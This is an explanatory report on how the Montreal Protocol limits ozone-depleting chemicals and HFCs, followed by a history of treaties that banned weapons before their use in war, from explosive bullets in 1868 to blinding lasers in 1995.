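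The protocol defines consumption as production plus imports minus exports. A country that makes 100 tonnes, imports 20 and exports 40 has consumed 80. Its government can calculate this from production and customs figures, without counting products such as spray cans. The limits apply to each group of chemicals as a whole, with each chemical weighted by how much ozone it destroys, so a tonne of CFC-115 counts as 0.6 tonnes of CFC-11. A country could therefore start with whichever cuts were cheapest.

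The parties can change the protocol by adjustment or by amendment. An adjustment alters the limits on chemicals that the protocol already covers. The parties have so far adopted every adjustment by consensus, but if they cannot reach it, they can adopt one by a two-thirds vote that includes a majority of the developing countries and a majority of the others. The adjustment binds every party six months after the official notice goes out, and no parliament has to approve it. Many shipping rules also change without fresh ratification, through a procedure called tacit acceptance. An amendment adds new chemicals or duties and, as with most treaties, needs fresh ratification.

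| Meeting | Adjustments | Amendments |
|---|---|---|
| London, 1990 | Developed countries to end CFCs and most halons by 2000 | Adds carbon tetrachloride and methyl chloroform; creates a fund for developing countries |
| Copenhagen, 1992 | Brings the end of halons forward to 1994 and of CFCs to 1996 | Adds methyl bromide, a pesticide, and HCFCs |
| Montreal, 1997 | Sets an end date for methyl bromide | Requires licences for imports and exports |
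| Beijing, 1999 | Tightens several developing-country limits | Adds bromochloromethane and limits HCFC production |
| Montreal, 2007 | Brings the end of HCFCs forward by about ten years | None |
| Kigali, 2016 | None of importance | Adds HFCs |

HCFCs, or hydrochlorofluorocarbons, were the first widely used substitutes for CFCs. They do less damage to the ozone layer because most of them break down before they reach the stratosphere. The parties accepted them as a stopgap and then set dates for phasing them out as well.

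### Why halving production was not enough

A gas that lasts for a century keeps accumulating even when emissions fall. In 1986 every trillion molecules of air included about 400 of CFC-12, a common refrigerant. A molecule of CFC-12 lasts about a hundred years on average, so sunlight destroyed about a hundredth of the stock, or 4, each year. Emissions added about 21, so the level rose by about 17 a year.

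If every country had halved its emissions at once, people would still have added about 10.5 molecules per trillion each year, far more than the 4 that sunlight destroyed. The level would have reached about 710 by 2050 and kept rising until sunlight destroyed as much as people released, at about 1,050, more than two and a half times the 1986 level. If emissions had stopped completely in 1986, the level would have fallen to about 210 by 2050.

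The actual 1987 terms were looser than this example, since they let developing countries start later and did not cover several other sources of chlorine. In 1998 scientists advising the parties compared the successive versions of the rules. They added up all the chlorine and bromine in the stratosphere, counting each bromine atom as many chlorine atoms because bromine destroys far more ozone.

| Rules | Approximate equivalent chlorine in 2050, parts per billion |
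|---|---|
| No treaty, with use growing 3 per cent a year | 17 |
| 1987 terms | 9 |
| After London, 1990 | 4.6 |
| After Copenhagen, 1992 | 2.2 |

In 1980, before the ozone hole was noticeable, the level was about 2. The 1987 terms account for slightly more than half of the improvement over having no treaty, but under those terms alone the level in 2050 would have been more than four times that of 1980. The ozone hole would have grown and persisted, so recovery required the revisions.

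### Panels, trade, compliance and money

Since 1990 the parties have had to review the limits at least every four years with the help of expert panels. One panel assesses the state of the ozone layer, and a second studies the effects of ultraviolet light on people, crops and materials. The third, the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel, judges which uses have workable substitutes and what they cost. Many of its members came from companies that used the chemicals. They had an interest in the panel's conclusions, but they also knew more than diplomats did about technical matters such as refrigeration and soldering. Once an engineer from one company had explained to the panel how to make a change, it was hard for a competitor to claim that the change was impossible.

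The latest full scientific assessment, for 2026, had not appeared by 5 December. NOAA, the American government's oceanic and atmospheric agency, says in *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026) that the 55-page executive summary is out and the full report will follow at the end of the year. Its official timetable gives 31 December. The report's subjects include the effect on ozone of injecting particles into the stratosphere, a proposed way to cool the Earth that was not under discussion in Montreal.

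Trade limits gave states a reason to join. From 1990 parties could not import the controlled chemicals from countries outside the treaty, and from 1993 they could not export to them. Parties also restricted imports of products that contained the chemicals, such as refrigerators and car air conditioners. A country that stayed out hoping to win business from those bound by the cuts would have lost access to its main markets and run short of supplies. South Korea, a large exporter of cars and electronics, joined in 1992. The limits worked mainly as a threat, and they applied to fewer states as more countries joined.

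Each party reports its own production and trade figures every year. If a party does not meet its obligations, the secretariat, another party or the party itself can refer the matter to an Implementation Committee of ten parties, two from each region. The committee usually asks the party for a plan with dates. It can recommend help, a warning or, as a last resort, suspending the party's rights under the treaty, such as the right to trade with other parties.

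The procedure had its hardest test in 1995, when Russia said it could not stop making CFCs by the 1996 deadline. The parties restricted its exports and asked for regular reports. Donor governments paid about $19 million to close its CFC factories, which stopped production by the end of 2000. A harsher response might have driven Russia out of the treaty. The committee still has regular work. In November 2025, the parties adopted nine of its proposed decisions, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin (2025), a reporting service on environmental talks.

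China and India had declined to sign in 1987. They used few CFCs but expected to use many more, and saw no reason to pay for a problem that richer countries had caused. In London in 1990 the parties created the Multilateral Fund, through which developed countries pay the extra cost of switching from CFCs in developing countries. For instance, if a factory must spend $2 million on new equipment that will save it $500,000, the fund can pay the other $1.5 million. Developed and developing countries each have seven seats on the fund's executive committee. China joined the protocol in 1991 and India in 1992.

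*How the Montreal Protocol Put the Stratospheric Ozone Layer on the Path* (2025), from the environmental policy group IGSD, lists "a commitment to fairness" among the reasons for the protocol's success. The donors were also protecting themselves, because without the fund, new refrigerator factories in Asia could have cancelled out the cuts that American and European firms had already paid for.

### DuPont and the case that the problem was easy

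DuPont, an American company, sold CFCs under the brand name Freon and made about a quarter of the world's supply. In the mid-1970s it promised to stop making them if credible evidence showed that they threatened health. It also attacked Molina and Rowland's work as speculation and helped found an industry lobby against new rules. Its scientists looked for substitutes, but the company largely dropped that research around 1981, when the Reagan administration made further American regulation look unlikely.

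In 1986 DuPont changed its position and supported an international limit on CFCs. It told officials that substitutes could be ready in about five years if governments gave customers a reason to buy them. It did not yet support eliminating CFCs. When three senators reminded its chairman, Richard Heckert, of the company's old promise, he replied on 4 March 1988 that the evidence did not justify dramatic cuts. The scientists' panel reported on 15 March, and nine days later DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs.

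In 1987 DuPont had no commercial process for making HFC-134a, the main substitute for CFCs, although a popular account says the company changed its position because it already had profitable substitutes. Its chemists knew of promising compounds, but toxicologists had years of tests to run. The substitutes would also cost several times as much as CFCs, so nobody would buy them while CFCs remained cheap. Limits on CFCs therefore had to come first, and DuPont stood to gain from them because it was better placed than most rivals to develop the replacements. The science probably also influenced the company's final decision, because it had opposed a phase-out less than two weeks before the panel reported, and the market hardly changed between then and the decision.

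Sceptics say the problem was easy to solve. About twenty companies made nearly all the world's CFCs, and the gases brought in only about 2 per cent of DuPont's revenue. The benefits were very large and went mostly to rich countries with many fair-skinned people. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the treaty would cost the United States about $21 billion and save it about $3.6 trillion by 2075, mostly by preventing deaths from skin cancer. By its estimates, the benefits to the United States would have far exceeded the costs even if it had acted alone.

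That objection is largely right about who had reason to act, but it understates how hard the technical problem looked at the time. Electronics firms had insisted that they needed CFC-113 to clean circuit boards. Within a few years, several were washing the boards with water or a solvent made from citrus peel, and others had changed their soldering so that the boards needed no cleaning. Some of these methods cost less than the CFCs. Firms had little reason to look for alternatives until the treaty threatened their supply of CFCs, so part of what looks easy in hindsight is a result of the treaty.

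### The world without the treaty

In 2009 a team led by Paul Newman of NASA ran an atmospheric model in which CFC use kept growing by 3 per cent a year. In the simulation, two-thirds of the world's ozone was gone by 2065, and the ultraviolet light reaching cities such as Washington had roughly doubled. The treaty has also slowed climate change, since CFCs are strong greenhouse gases. IISD, a Canadian research institute, cites an estimate that the protocol's original measures will avert up to 1°C of warming by 2050.

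The chemistry in these models is well tested, but the assumption about growth is much less certain. Consumers and governments had already cut the use of spray cans in the 1970s without a treaty, and a visible ozone hole would surely have led to more national bans. The economists James Murdoch and Todd Sandler argued in 1997 that the reductions countries made up to 1989 were about what each would have chosen in its own interest. The projection of two-thirds is therefore an upper estimate of the treaty's effect. But national bans would probably not have stopped production in China and India, which joined after they were offered money at the London meeting. Most of the world's growth in demand was going to come from countries like them.

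Measurements support the claim that the protocol has had a large effect. Since about 2000, the concentration of ozone-depleting chemicals in the Antarctic stratosphere has fallen about a third of the way back to its level before the ozone hole, according to the World Meteorological Organization (WMO) in *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* (2025). Under current policies, WMO expects ozone to return to 1980 levels by about 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere.

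The size of the hole in any one year is weaker evidence of recovery, because it depends heavily on the weather. The 2025 hole was small, but NOAA (2026) reported that the 2026 hole was the seventh-largest in 48 years of records, averaging 25 million square kilometres at the height of the season. Unusually strong winds circling Antarctica had kept the air cold enough for the clouds on which chlorine does most of its damage. Newman estimated that the 2026 hole could have been about 3.5 million square kilometres larger if ozone-depleting chemicals had been at their 2000 levels.

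### Illicit CFC-11 in eastern China

In May 2018 Stephen Montzka of NOAA and colleagues reported that the amount of CFC-11 in the air was falling only half as fast as it had before 2012. Every country had been due to stop making the gas by 2010, so the main sources should have been old foam and refrigerators, which release a little less each year. Instead, annual emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes, or roughly a quarter. The measurements suggested that the increase came from eastern Asia.

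Within weeks the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, found Chinese foam makers who admitted to using CFC-11 because it was cheaper than the legal alternatives. In 2019 another team combined readings from monitoring stations on a South Korean and a Japanese island with models of the wind, and traced between 40 and 60 per cent of the increase in emissions to eastern China, mainly the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. Chinese inspectors said they had found only small illegal stocks, far less than the air samples implied. But the government stepped up inspections, and by 2019 global emissions had dropped back to about their earlier level. The episode probably delayed the ozone layer's recovery only slightly.

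China's official reports had shown no such production. The protocol has no inspectors, so the discovery depended on scientists who happened to be measuring the air. They could name the provinces because two stations were downwind. This is an advantage of the ozone case, since a Soviet plant growing anthrax left no such trace in air samples thousands of kilometres away, but it depends on keeping stations open in the right places.

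### The Kigali Amendment

As the protocol phased out CFCs and then HCFCs, manufacturers turned to hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs). These contain no chlorine and do not deplete the ozone layer, but many of them warm the climate thousands of times as much as the same weight of carbon dioxide. By 2016 HFC consumption was growing by 10 to 15 per cent a year. The Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026) attributes this growth mainly to the need to replace the phased-out chemicals and to rising demand for cooling.

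Adding HFCs to an ozone treaty was legally awkward. The parties justified it by citing the Vienna Convention, which also covers harmful changes in climate that affect the ozone layer. The practical case was easier to make, because the ozone parties already knew how to limit a small number of manufacturers and their fund already dealt with the same refrigerator factories. The climate treaties, by contrast, set emissions targets and left each country to decide how to meet them. Kaur, Doniger and colleagues (2026), in *10 Years After Kigali*, say that their organisation, NRDC, was among the first to propose the change, in 2008. Delegates agreed to it after an all-night session in Kigali, Rwanda, in October 2016.

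The amendment phases HFCs down, so some use can continue. Developed countries began cutting their use in 2019 and must cut it by 85 per cent by 2036. Most developing countries froze their use in 2024 and must cut it by 80 per cent by 2045. A smaller group, including India and several hot, oil-producing states, starts in 2028 and must cut its use by 85 per cent by 2047. By mid-November 2026, 176 of the protocol's 198 parties had ratified the amendment, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026). They include the United States, China and India.

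The Ozone Secretariat reports that world production and consumption of HFCs peaked in 2023 and fell in 2024, and that almost all parties have met their first targets. It expected HFC emissions to almost triple between 2020 and 2050 without the Kigali Amendment, and projects that the agreed cuts will avoid up to 0.5°C of warming by 2100. Another of its estimates is about 1°C, but that includes warming avoided through more efficient air conditioners, which the amendment encourages but does not require.

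The Kigali Amendment is strong evidence that the protocol could stay relevant as threats changed, but the response was slow. Countries agreed to limit HFCs almost three decades after they agreed to limit the CFCs that HFCs replaced, and the last countries will make their final HFC cuts thirty-one years after the amendment.

### Feedstocks

The protocol exempts chemicals that factories use up in making other products, such as plastics. Negotiators assumed that only about 0.5 per cent of these feedstocks would leak and that their use would shrink. *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer* (Reimann, Western and colleagues, 2026) found both assumptions wrong. Feedstock use rose by 163 per cent between 2000 and 2024, and about 3.6 per cent now escapes, according to a summary in Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026). At current rates, the leaks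 could delay the ozone layer's recovery outside the polar regions by about seven years, to around 2073.

That date is later than the WMO's 2040 because the study seems to measure recovery by the amount of chlorine and bromine left in the stratosphere. Ozone itself should recover sooner, partly because carbon dioxide cools the upper stratosphere and slows the reactions that destroy ozone. The delay is serious, but it does much less harm than the treaty has prevented.

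An adjustment could not easily deal with feedstocks, because the protocol's definition of production exempts them. A group discussed them at the November 2025 meeting but failed to agree on any action. Down To Earth also mentions a newer threat to ozone that the treaty's list of chemicals does not cover, from rockets and from satellites that burn up on re-entry.

### The meeting of November 2026

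The parties returned to Kigali from 2 to 7 November 2026 for the amendment's tenth anniversary and agreed on $695 million for the Multilateral Fund for 2027 to 2029. Of that, $360 million is new money and $335 million is left over from earlier years. The technology panel had estimated that developing countries would need between $1.23 billion and $1.69 billion, according to allAfrica. The package covers a little over half of the lower figure and is well below the $965 million agreed for the previous three years.

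The secretariat called this support "continued and adequate". That seems inconsistent with the panel's estimate, unless many projects turn out cheaper or start later than planned. The shortfall also comes during two overlapping transitions. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–17 July 2026* (2026) notes that the parties are finishing phasing out HCFCs as they start to phase down HFCs, and many developing countries must pay for both at once.

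Delegates also discussed HFC-23, one of the most powerful greenhouse gases under the protocol. Factories produce it as a by-product when they make HCFC-22, a refrigerant that is also a feedstock for non-stick plastics. The Kigali Amendment requires parties to destroy it as far as practicable. In 2018 scientists measured emissions of about 16,000 tonnes, compared with about 2,400 expected from the destruction that governments had reported. Even a large Chinese release would not have broken the amendment then, because China had not ratified it. China ratified in 2021, and the gap between measured and expected emissions has remained.

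The gap between the emissions that monitoring stations detect and those that countries report is still officially unexplained. The parties encouraged governments to share measurements voluntarily and asked the scientific panel for more analysis. They disagree partly about whose numbers to trust, and according to IISD, the gap was one of the more contentious subjects at the previous year's meeting. If the stations' measurements are right, some factories are releasing gas that their governments believe, or at least say, was destroyed.

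More stations would help to find out where. In September 2026 WMO had warned that the ability to track the ozone layer's long-term recovery was disappearing, according to Arete News' *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks* (2026). Delegates in Kigali considered new stations in regions that have few, particularly in the global South. They also discussed who would pay, who would own the data and who would be liable. They accepted the need for new stations but could not agree on the arrangements for host countries, and adopted no decision.

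Delegates also failed to agree on a proposal to strengthen the treaty's institutions in the areas of import licences, data reporting and illegal trade. They could not agree even on a list of tools for parties to use voluntarily, and will take up the proposal again next year. To save money, they agreed to try a four-day working group meeting instead of the usual five days. For now, CFC-11 or HFC-23 emissions from a factory in a region without monitoring stations might show up in the global totals, but scientists would have great difficulty identifying the country they came from.

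## Weapons banned before they were used in war

States have tried several times since 1868 to ban weapons that no army had yet used. They have kept two of these bans fairly well, on explosive bullets and on blinding lasers. They let a ban on bombing from balloons lapse as aircraft became more promising, and they broke a ban on gas shells in the First World War. The record is mixed even though banning an unused weapon looks easier than limiting products in everyday use, as the Montreal Protocol did.

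### Explosive bullets, 1868

In 1863 the Russian army developed a bullet that exploded on hitting a hard surface, to blow up ammunition wagons. An 1867 version also exploded on contact with soft targets, such as the human body. According to *St Petersburg Declaration relating to Explosive Projectiles, 1868*, a page on the Swedish legal website lagen.nu, Russia did not want to use the new bullet or let another country benefit from it, so it proposed a ban.

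Officers and diplomats meeting in St Petersburg in late 1868 agreed that their countries would not use explosive or incendiary projectiles lighter than 400 grams in wars with one another. The limit separated rifle bullets from artillery shells. A shell could disable several men or wreck a gun, but a rifle bullet usually hit only one man, and an ordinary bullet was enough to put him out of the fight.

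The preamble turned this reasoning into a general principle. The *Declaration Renouncing the Use, in Time of War, of Explosive Projectiles*, as published by the International Committee of the Red Cross, states that the only legitimate aim in war is to weaken the enemy's forces. Disabling soldiers is enough for that, so weapons that "uselessly aggravate the sufferings of disabled men" exceed that aim.

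Nineteen states joined, nearly all of them European. The ban protected only them, and it lapsed if an outsider entered a war between parties. These limits suited Britain, which relied on better weapons to offset its small army and wanted to stay free to choose its weapons in colonial wars. The parties also promised to consult again when science improved weapons further and somebody made a precise proposal, but they set no date and made nobody responsible for calling a meeting.

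Armies have mostly kept to the 1868 declaration's ban on explosive and incendiary bullets when shooting at people. But in 1916 Britain gave its pilots such bullets to use against German airships, because ordinary bullets left only small holes in the gasbags and did not set the hydrogen alight. In 1923, lawyers drafted rules for air warfare that allowed the bullets to be used by or against aircraft, even by countries that had joined the declaration. Many lawyers now read the ban as covering only bullets meant to explode inside a human body.

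### Expanding bullets, 1899

Finabel (2026), a European military organisation, notes that soldiers before the mid-nineteenth century fired soft lead bullets, which tended to deform and expand on impact. By the 1890s armies had changed to smaller, faster bullets with a hard metal jacket, which made neater wounds. British officers in India complained that men kept charging after being hit. The ammunition factory at Dum Dum, near Calcutta, responded by making a bullet with an exposed lead tip that flattened on impact.

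British troops fired dum-dum bullets on India's north-west frontier in 1897 and 1898, so the ban that followed was early only in that European armies had not yet used them on one another. Critics in Parliament asked in 1898 whether the bullets were legal. Ministers answered that the 1868 declaration did not apply because the bullets did not explode, but they found it harder to deny that the bullets went against the declaration's spirit.

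Governments debated a ban on expanding bullets at the Hague Peace Conference of 1899, which Russia had called to discuss limits on arms. Sir John Ardagh, a British delegate, argued that a wounded soldier in a "civilised" war would lie down and wait for help, but a wounded "savage" would keep coming. The chairman replied that the proposed wording was close to language Britain had accepted in 1868. Only Britain and the United States voted against the ban.

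The ban on expanding bullets would mainly disadvantage Britain, so the other delegations were not acting purely out of humanity. Britain joined in 1907 because staying out was damaging its reputation, although some of its officers still wanted the bullets. It gave up less than it seems, because in 1910 its army adopted a pointed, fully jacketed bullet that tended to turn over inside the body, causing severe wounds without expanding.

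### Bombs from balloons, 1899 and 1907

Austria had tried to bomb Venice from unmanned balloons in 1849, with little success. The delegates at The Hague at first favoured a permanent ban on dropping explosives from the air. William Crozier, an American officer, persuaded them to limit it to five years. He argued that existing balloons could not be aimed, so their bombs would hit people at random, but that steerable balloons might one day strike military targets and shorten a war. The ban also covered "other new methods of a similar nature", which included the aeroplane, four years before the Wright brothers flew one. It expired in September 1905.

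When governments met again at The Hague in 1907, France had a military airship and Count Zeppelin's were flying in Germany. France, Germany and Italy opposed renewing the 1899 declaration, since each was ahead in aviation and expected to gain from its lead. Britain had refused to join in 1899 but now supported renewal, because it feared that aircraft would fly over the navy that protected it. Governments still adopted a new declaration. The UK Parliament's *International Declaration Prohibiting the Discharge of Projectiles and Explosives from Balloons* (1907) lists the states that accepted it, and France, Germany, Italy, Japan and Russia are not among them. Like the 1868 declaration, it ceased to bind anyone once a state that had not accepted it joined the war, so it could not restrain anybody in a general European war.

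An Italian pilot dropped the first bombs from an aeroplane in November 1911, on Ottoman positions in Libya. By 1918 all the main powers had bombed enemy cities.

The 1907 Hague declaration against dropping explosives from balloons was to last until the close of a third peace conference. The First World War broke out before that conference could meet, and no government revived the plan. *Hague Declaration (XIV) on Explosives from Balloons, 1907*, on lagen.nu, therefore still lists the ban as in force, with 48 parties, though air forces ignore it.

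In 1907 delegates also amended the rules of land war to forbid attacks "by whatever means" on undefended towns, a phrase meant to include attacks from the air. This restricted the choice of target but left armies free to have aircraft. Belligerents, however, could call almost any town with troops or guns in it defended. Scharre and Lamberth (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, find that under early rules for both bombers and submarines, states held back at first, then discovered in wartime how hard the rules were to follow. A crew aiming at a railway yard from several thousand metres up, for instance, was likely to hit the houses around it.

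Later attempts to limit the aircraft themselves failed. Ford (2021), in *Challenges of Weapon Technology Limitation, 1874-2021*, describes League of Nations talks in 1926 and 1927 where governments argued over whether to measure air power by engine horsepower, payload or personnel. Each preferred the measure that favoured its own air force. They also worried that a country with many airliners could convert them into bombers.

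### Gas shells, 1899

The 1899 conference also banned shells that spread poison gas, before anyone had made one. According to the ICRC's *Declaration (IV,2) concerning Asphyxiating Gases*, the parties gave up "projectiles the sole object of which is the diffusion of asphyxiating or deleterious gases". Alfred Mahan, an American naval delegate, objected that no one could show such shells were cruel before they existed, and the United States did not join.

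The 1899 Hague declaration banned projectiles whose sole object was to spread asphyxiating or harmful gases, and Germany found ways around both "projectiles" and "sole object". In October 1914 its gunners fired shells at Neuve-Chapelle that held shrapnel as well as an irritant powder, so spreading the irritant was not their sole object. On 22 April 1915, near Ypres, its troops opened nearly 6,000 cylinders of chlorine, which were not projectiles, and let the wind carry the gas into French trenches. Britain and France soon responded with gas clouds, and in 1916 both sides began firing large numbers of shells filled mainly with lethal gas, which breached the declaration on any reading. Under its own terms, the declaration stopped applying once a country that was not a party to it joined the war, which happened at the latest in April 1917, when the United States entered.

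Different wording in the 1899 declaration might have denied Germany its excuses for using gas, but it would hardly have kept gas out of the war. By 1915 Germany's generals were so desperate to break through the trenches that they were willing to try almost anything. The broader Geneva Protocol of 1925 soon became more important than the declaration, but states still maintain the older text. The Dutch government, which keeps its records, notes that newly independent Montenegro took on its obligations in 2007.

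### Changing the environment as a weapon, 1977

From 1967 to 1972 American aircraft flew about 2,600 cloud-seeding missions over Indochina, mainly over Laos, to lengthen the monsoon and turn North Vietnam's supply routes to mud. Intelligence analysts guessed that rainfall had risen by up to 30 per cent in some places, but nobody could be sure how much would have fallen without the seeding. Journalists exposed the operation in 1971 and 1972, and the Pentagon admitted it to the Senate in 1974.

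By then senators were calling for a treaty. The United States and the Soviet Union presented identical drafts in August 1975, and the Environmental Modification Convention opened for signature in May 1977. It forbids parties to deliberately manipulate natural processes for hostile purposes against one another if the effects are "widespread, long-lasting or severe". The negotiators' examples included earthquakes, tsunamis and changes in ocean currents, which no army could bring about.

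They also recorded what the three thresholds meant:

- **Widespread:** covering an area of several hundred square kilometres.
- **Long-lasting:** continuing for months, or about a season.
- **Severe:** causing serious or significant disruption or harm to human life, natural and economic resources or other assets.

Meeting any one of these thresholds is enough. Suppose an army seeds clouds over a valley of 50 square kilometres for two weeks and washes out a military road. The area is too small and the time too short, so the convention forbids the operation only if the damage counts as severe. If the same rain caused damage across 500 square kilometres, it would be illegal even if it stopped after a week. Some governments complained during the talks that the thresholds seemed to legitimise small-scale weather warfare. The convention also leaves states free to do research and modify the weather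 for peaceful purposes.

The superpowers gave up very little by accepting the ban, because rainmaking had been an uncertain way to slow down trucks and an artificial hurricane was as likely to hit an ally as an enemy.

Parties to the Environmental Modification Convention have met to review it only twice, in 1984 and 1992. The second meeting came soon after Iraqi troops set fire to more than 600 oil wells in Kuwait. Iraq had signed the convention but not ratified it, and burning oil is not obviously a manipulation of natural processes. The conference agreed that the convention forbids herbicides in war if they upset a region's ecological balance and cause widespread, long-lasting or severe effects. American forces had sprayed herbicides over large areas of South Vietnam during the Vietnam War.

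The convention then went dormant. It has no secretariat, budget or regular reports, so nothing happens unless a party asks for it. Its rules guaranteed only the first review conference. After ten years without a meeting, the UN secretary-general is supposed to ask the parties whether they want one, and ten positive replies are enough to convene it. There are nearly eighty parties, but no conference has met since 1992. No party is known to have made a formal complaint. Governments have little reason to meet because nobody has a working weather weapon.

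Any party to the dormant treaty can still ask the secretary-general to convene a committee of experts, which must happen within a month. That could matter if a country accused another of causing a drought by spraying particles into the stratosphere to cool the Earth. But the experts can only report facts, and a complaint then goes to the Security Council. The accuser would also have to show that the spraying was hostile. The parties have not discussed such cases, though they might have if they had met regularly.

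### Blinding lasers, 1995

Armies have used lasers since the 1960s to measure distances and guide bombs. These beams can also burn a person's retina, and by the 1980s several countries were interested in using lasers against enemy soldiers' eyes and optical sights. In 1986 Sweden and Switzerland proposed a ban on blinding weapons at an international Red Cross conference. The proposal failed because most governments thought such weapons were science fiction.

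The ICRC kept the subject under discussion by calling four meetings of experts between 1989 and 1991. Doctors at the meetings explained that surgeons cannot repair a badly burned retina and that sudden blindness does lasting psychological harm. Since there were no victims of blinding lasers to show, the ICRC used photographs of soldiers whom gas had blinded in the First World War. It titled a 1994 pamphlet *Blinding weapons: gas 1918 … lasers 1990s?*

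The case for banning blinding lasers also appealed to armies' self-interest. Human Rights Watch's *Precedent for Preemption* recalls that experts expected rich countries to have the weapon to themselves for at most 20 or 30 years, and that the ICRC expected it to cost no more than an ordinary rifle. At that price, terrorists could have bought it too. Human Rights Watch had campaigned for the ban and wrote this account in 2015 to support one on autonomous weapons, so it has reason to stress the power of humanitarian argument. But the point about cost was a warning to well-armed states that they would soon be targets.

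Two blinding weapons went on sale in early 1995, including the ZM-87, a Chinese laser on a tripod whose makers advertised that it could injure eyes two or three kilometres away. This made the threat hard to dismiss as fiction. The US Army also planned to buy a laser that soldiers would mount on a rifle. The American government had resisted an international ban, partly because it feared that a soldier who accidentally blinded someone with a rangefinder could face charges. In September 1995 William Perry, the defence secretary, announced that the Pentagon prohibited lasers designed to blind people permanently. The army's rifle-mounted laser was cancelled soon afterwards, and states adopted the international ban in Vienna on 13 October as a protocol to the 1980 convention on conventional weapons.

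The protocol forbids states to use, or to transfer to anyone, laser weapons designed, "as their sole combat function or as one of their combat functions", to blind the naked eye permanently. The words "or as one of their combat functions" mean that a maker cannot escape the ban by giving a blinding laser a second purpose. They close the gap that "sole object" had left in the 1899 gas declaration, whether or not the drafters had that declaration in mind.

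In other respects the protocol is narrow. It leaves states free to:

- use lasers to measure distances, guide weapons or destroy equipment, even if they blind someone by accident;
- attack sights and binoculars, including when a soldier is looking through them;
- dazzle people temporarily, as American troops did at checkpoints in Iraq;
- develop, make and store blinding lasers, provided they do not use them or pass them on.

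Parties to the Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons must take all feasible precautions against permanently blinding people when they use other lasers. Under Article 4, a person is blind if their sight is worse than 20/200 in both eyes, with no prospect of recovery. Someone with 20/200 vision has to stand about 6 metres from an object that a person with normal sight could make out at 60.

No army is known to have used a laser designed to blind people since the protocol banned such weapons. *How Lessons Learned from the CCW Can Help Guide the Regulation*, published by the Lieber Institute at the US military academy at West Point, argues that a clear early limit shaped how armies later developed lasers, whereas landmines were harder to regulate because armies already had them. Human Rights Watch suggests that stigma has restrained even states that have not joined the protocol. Armies may also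 have seen little advantage in the weapon. Smoke, fog and tinted goggles can weaken a laser, and a soldier who can aim one at an enemy's face can usually shoot him instead.

### Do states ban only what they do not need?

Sarah Percy and Neil Renic defend early bans in their 2025 *International Affairs* article, *A matter of time*. They argue that people should judge such a ban both by whether it controlled the weapon and by what later negotiators built on it. Someone who wants to ban a new weapon has no victims to point to and must compare it to something people already condemn. Each ban, even a failed one, gives later campaigners more comparisons and legal phrases to use. Negotiators drew on the 1868 declaration in this way in 1899, and its principle also lies behind a 1980 ban on weapons whose fragments X-rays cannot detect.

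Air warfare is Percy and Renic's hardest case. When French aircraft bombed German factories in 1915, France felt obliged to explain that the factories made poison gas. Governments never adopted the air warfare rules of 1923, but the League of Nations cited them in the 1930s when it condemned the bombing of cities in Spain and China. A Tokyo court treated the 1923 rules as law in 1963 when it considered the atomic bombings. In 1977 states agreed on binding rules for attacks from the air against targets on land. Percy and Renic concede that, for most of the century, the law fell tragically short of protecting civilians.

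The opposing view is that states ban only weapons they do not need. In a careful version of this view, *Regulation-Tolerant Weapons, Regulation-Resistant Weapons and the Law of War* (Watts, 2015) suggests that a weapon's effectiveness may matter most, especially if it can reach enemies that other weapons cannot or win a war outright. Flame weapons cause severe burns, but they reach soldiers in bunkers, and states have kept the right to use them against enemy troops. Watts also thinks a ban is more likely if doctors cannot treat the injury, which fits the ban on blinding lasers well.

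Watts accepts that weapons not yet in service have been somewhat easier to ban, but doubts that timing is the cause. States seldom deploy a weapon that plainly breaks existing law, so the weapons they have not deployed may be ones they did not much want. He also allows for exceptions, and says that politics, culture or personalities may matter more than the weapon's characteristics.

The early bans mostly bear him out on whether states obey:

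| Weapon | Value to states when they banned it | What happened later |
|---|---|---|
| Explosive bullets | Slight against soldiers | Britain used them against airships in 1916 |
| Expanding bullets | High for Britain, slight for the others | Britain gave them up in 1907 |
| Bombs from balloons | Slight in 1899 | Five major powers refused to renew the ban |
| Gas shells | Unknown | Both sides used them in the First World War |
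| Environmental modification | Doubtful | No effective weapon has appeared |
| Blinding lasers | Limited, and easy for enemies to copy | No known use |

Britain's change of mind on expanding bullets is the main exception. Percy and Renic add that a weapon's military promise can also help a ban, because states that expect to be its victims will support one, as Britain did over aircraft in 1907. This is a fair correction to the simplest version of the opposing view, but Britain's support achieved little because the countries that expected to gain from aircraft stayed out. Scharre and Lamberth take a middle position. They agree that military value matters most but think states weigh it against how horrible a weapon seems, so banning a useful weapon is difficult but not impossible.

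Watts mainly asks whether states will accept limits on a weapon, while Percy and Renic also ask what effect a ban has after it fails. A broken ban can still lead to useful law, so the gas attacks of 1915 do not refute Percy and Renic's view. The later treaties do not prove it either, because governments had seen what gas and bombing did, which gave them an obvious reason to ban gas in 1925 and to protect civilians from bombing in 1977. They might have reached the same agreements without the earlier texts.

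An experiment offers more direct evidence that the wording of old treaties can affect new weapons. Canfil (2026), in *Convergent Flexibility*, recruited 450 national security lawyers for a writing contest with $25,000 in prizes. Each wrote a brief on whether an existing treaty covered an invented technology. Canfil randomly varied the precision of the treaty, the novelty of the technology and whether the client government wanted permission to use it. He found that general wording, which names a broad category, made lawyers more likely to read the treaty as covering the new technology, while vague wording, which leaves a category's boundaries unclear, made them more likely to disagree.

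The principle of 1868 is both general and vague. It covers every weapon, including ones nobody has thought of, but whether a weapon causes suffering "uselessly" is a matter of opinion. Watts observes that nearly all states accept the principle but have never agreed on what it means. Some English versions condemn weapons "calculated to cause" unnecessary suffering, which suggests that the designer must have intended it, while others condemn weapons "of a nature to cause" it, regardless of intent. Canfil's experiment also measured what lawyers advise, which a commander who is losing a war may ignore.

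Archives could help to separate the two explanations. If a defence ministry's records showed that its generals wanted a weapon, could afford it and dropped it because lawyers cited an early ban, then the ban, not a lack of usefulness, would explain the decision. Britain's papers on expanding bullets come close to showing this, though the army soon had a legal substitute. Records of the American decision on lasers in 1995 would also be worth checking, since the Pentagon gave up a weapon it was about to buy. Watts points out, however, that the American lasers then in development seem to have been mainly for use against sights, which the protocol allowed.

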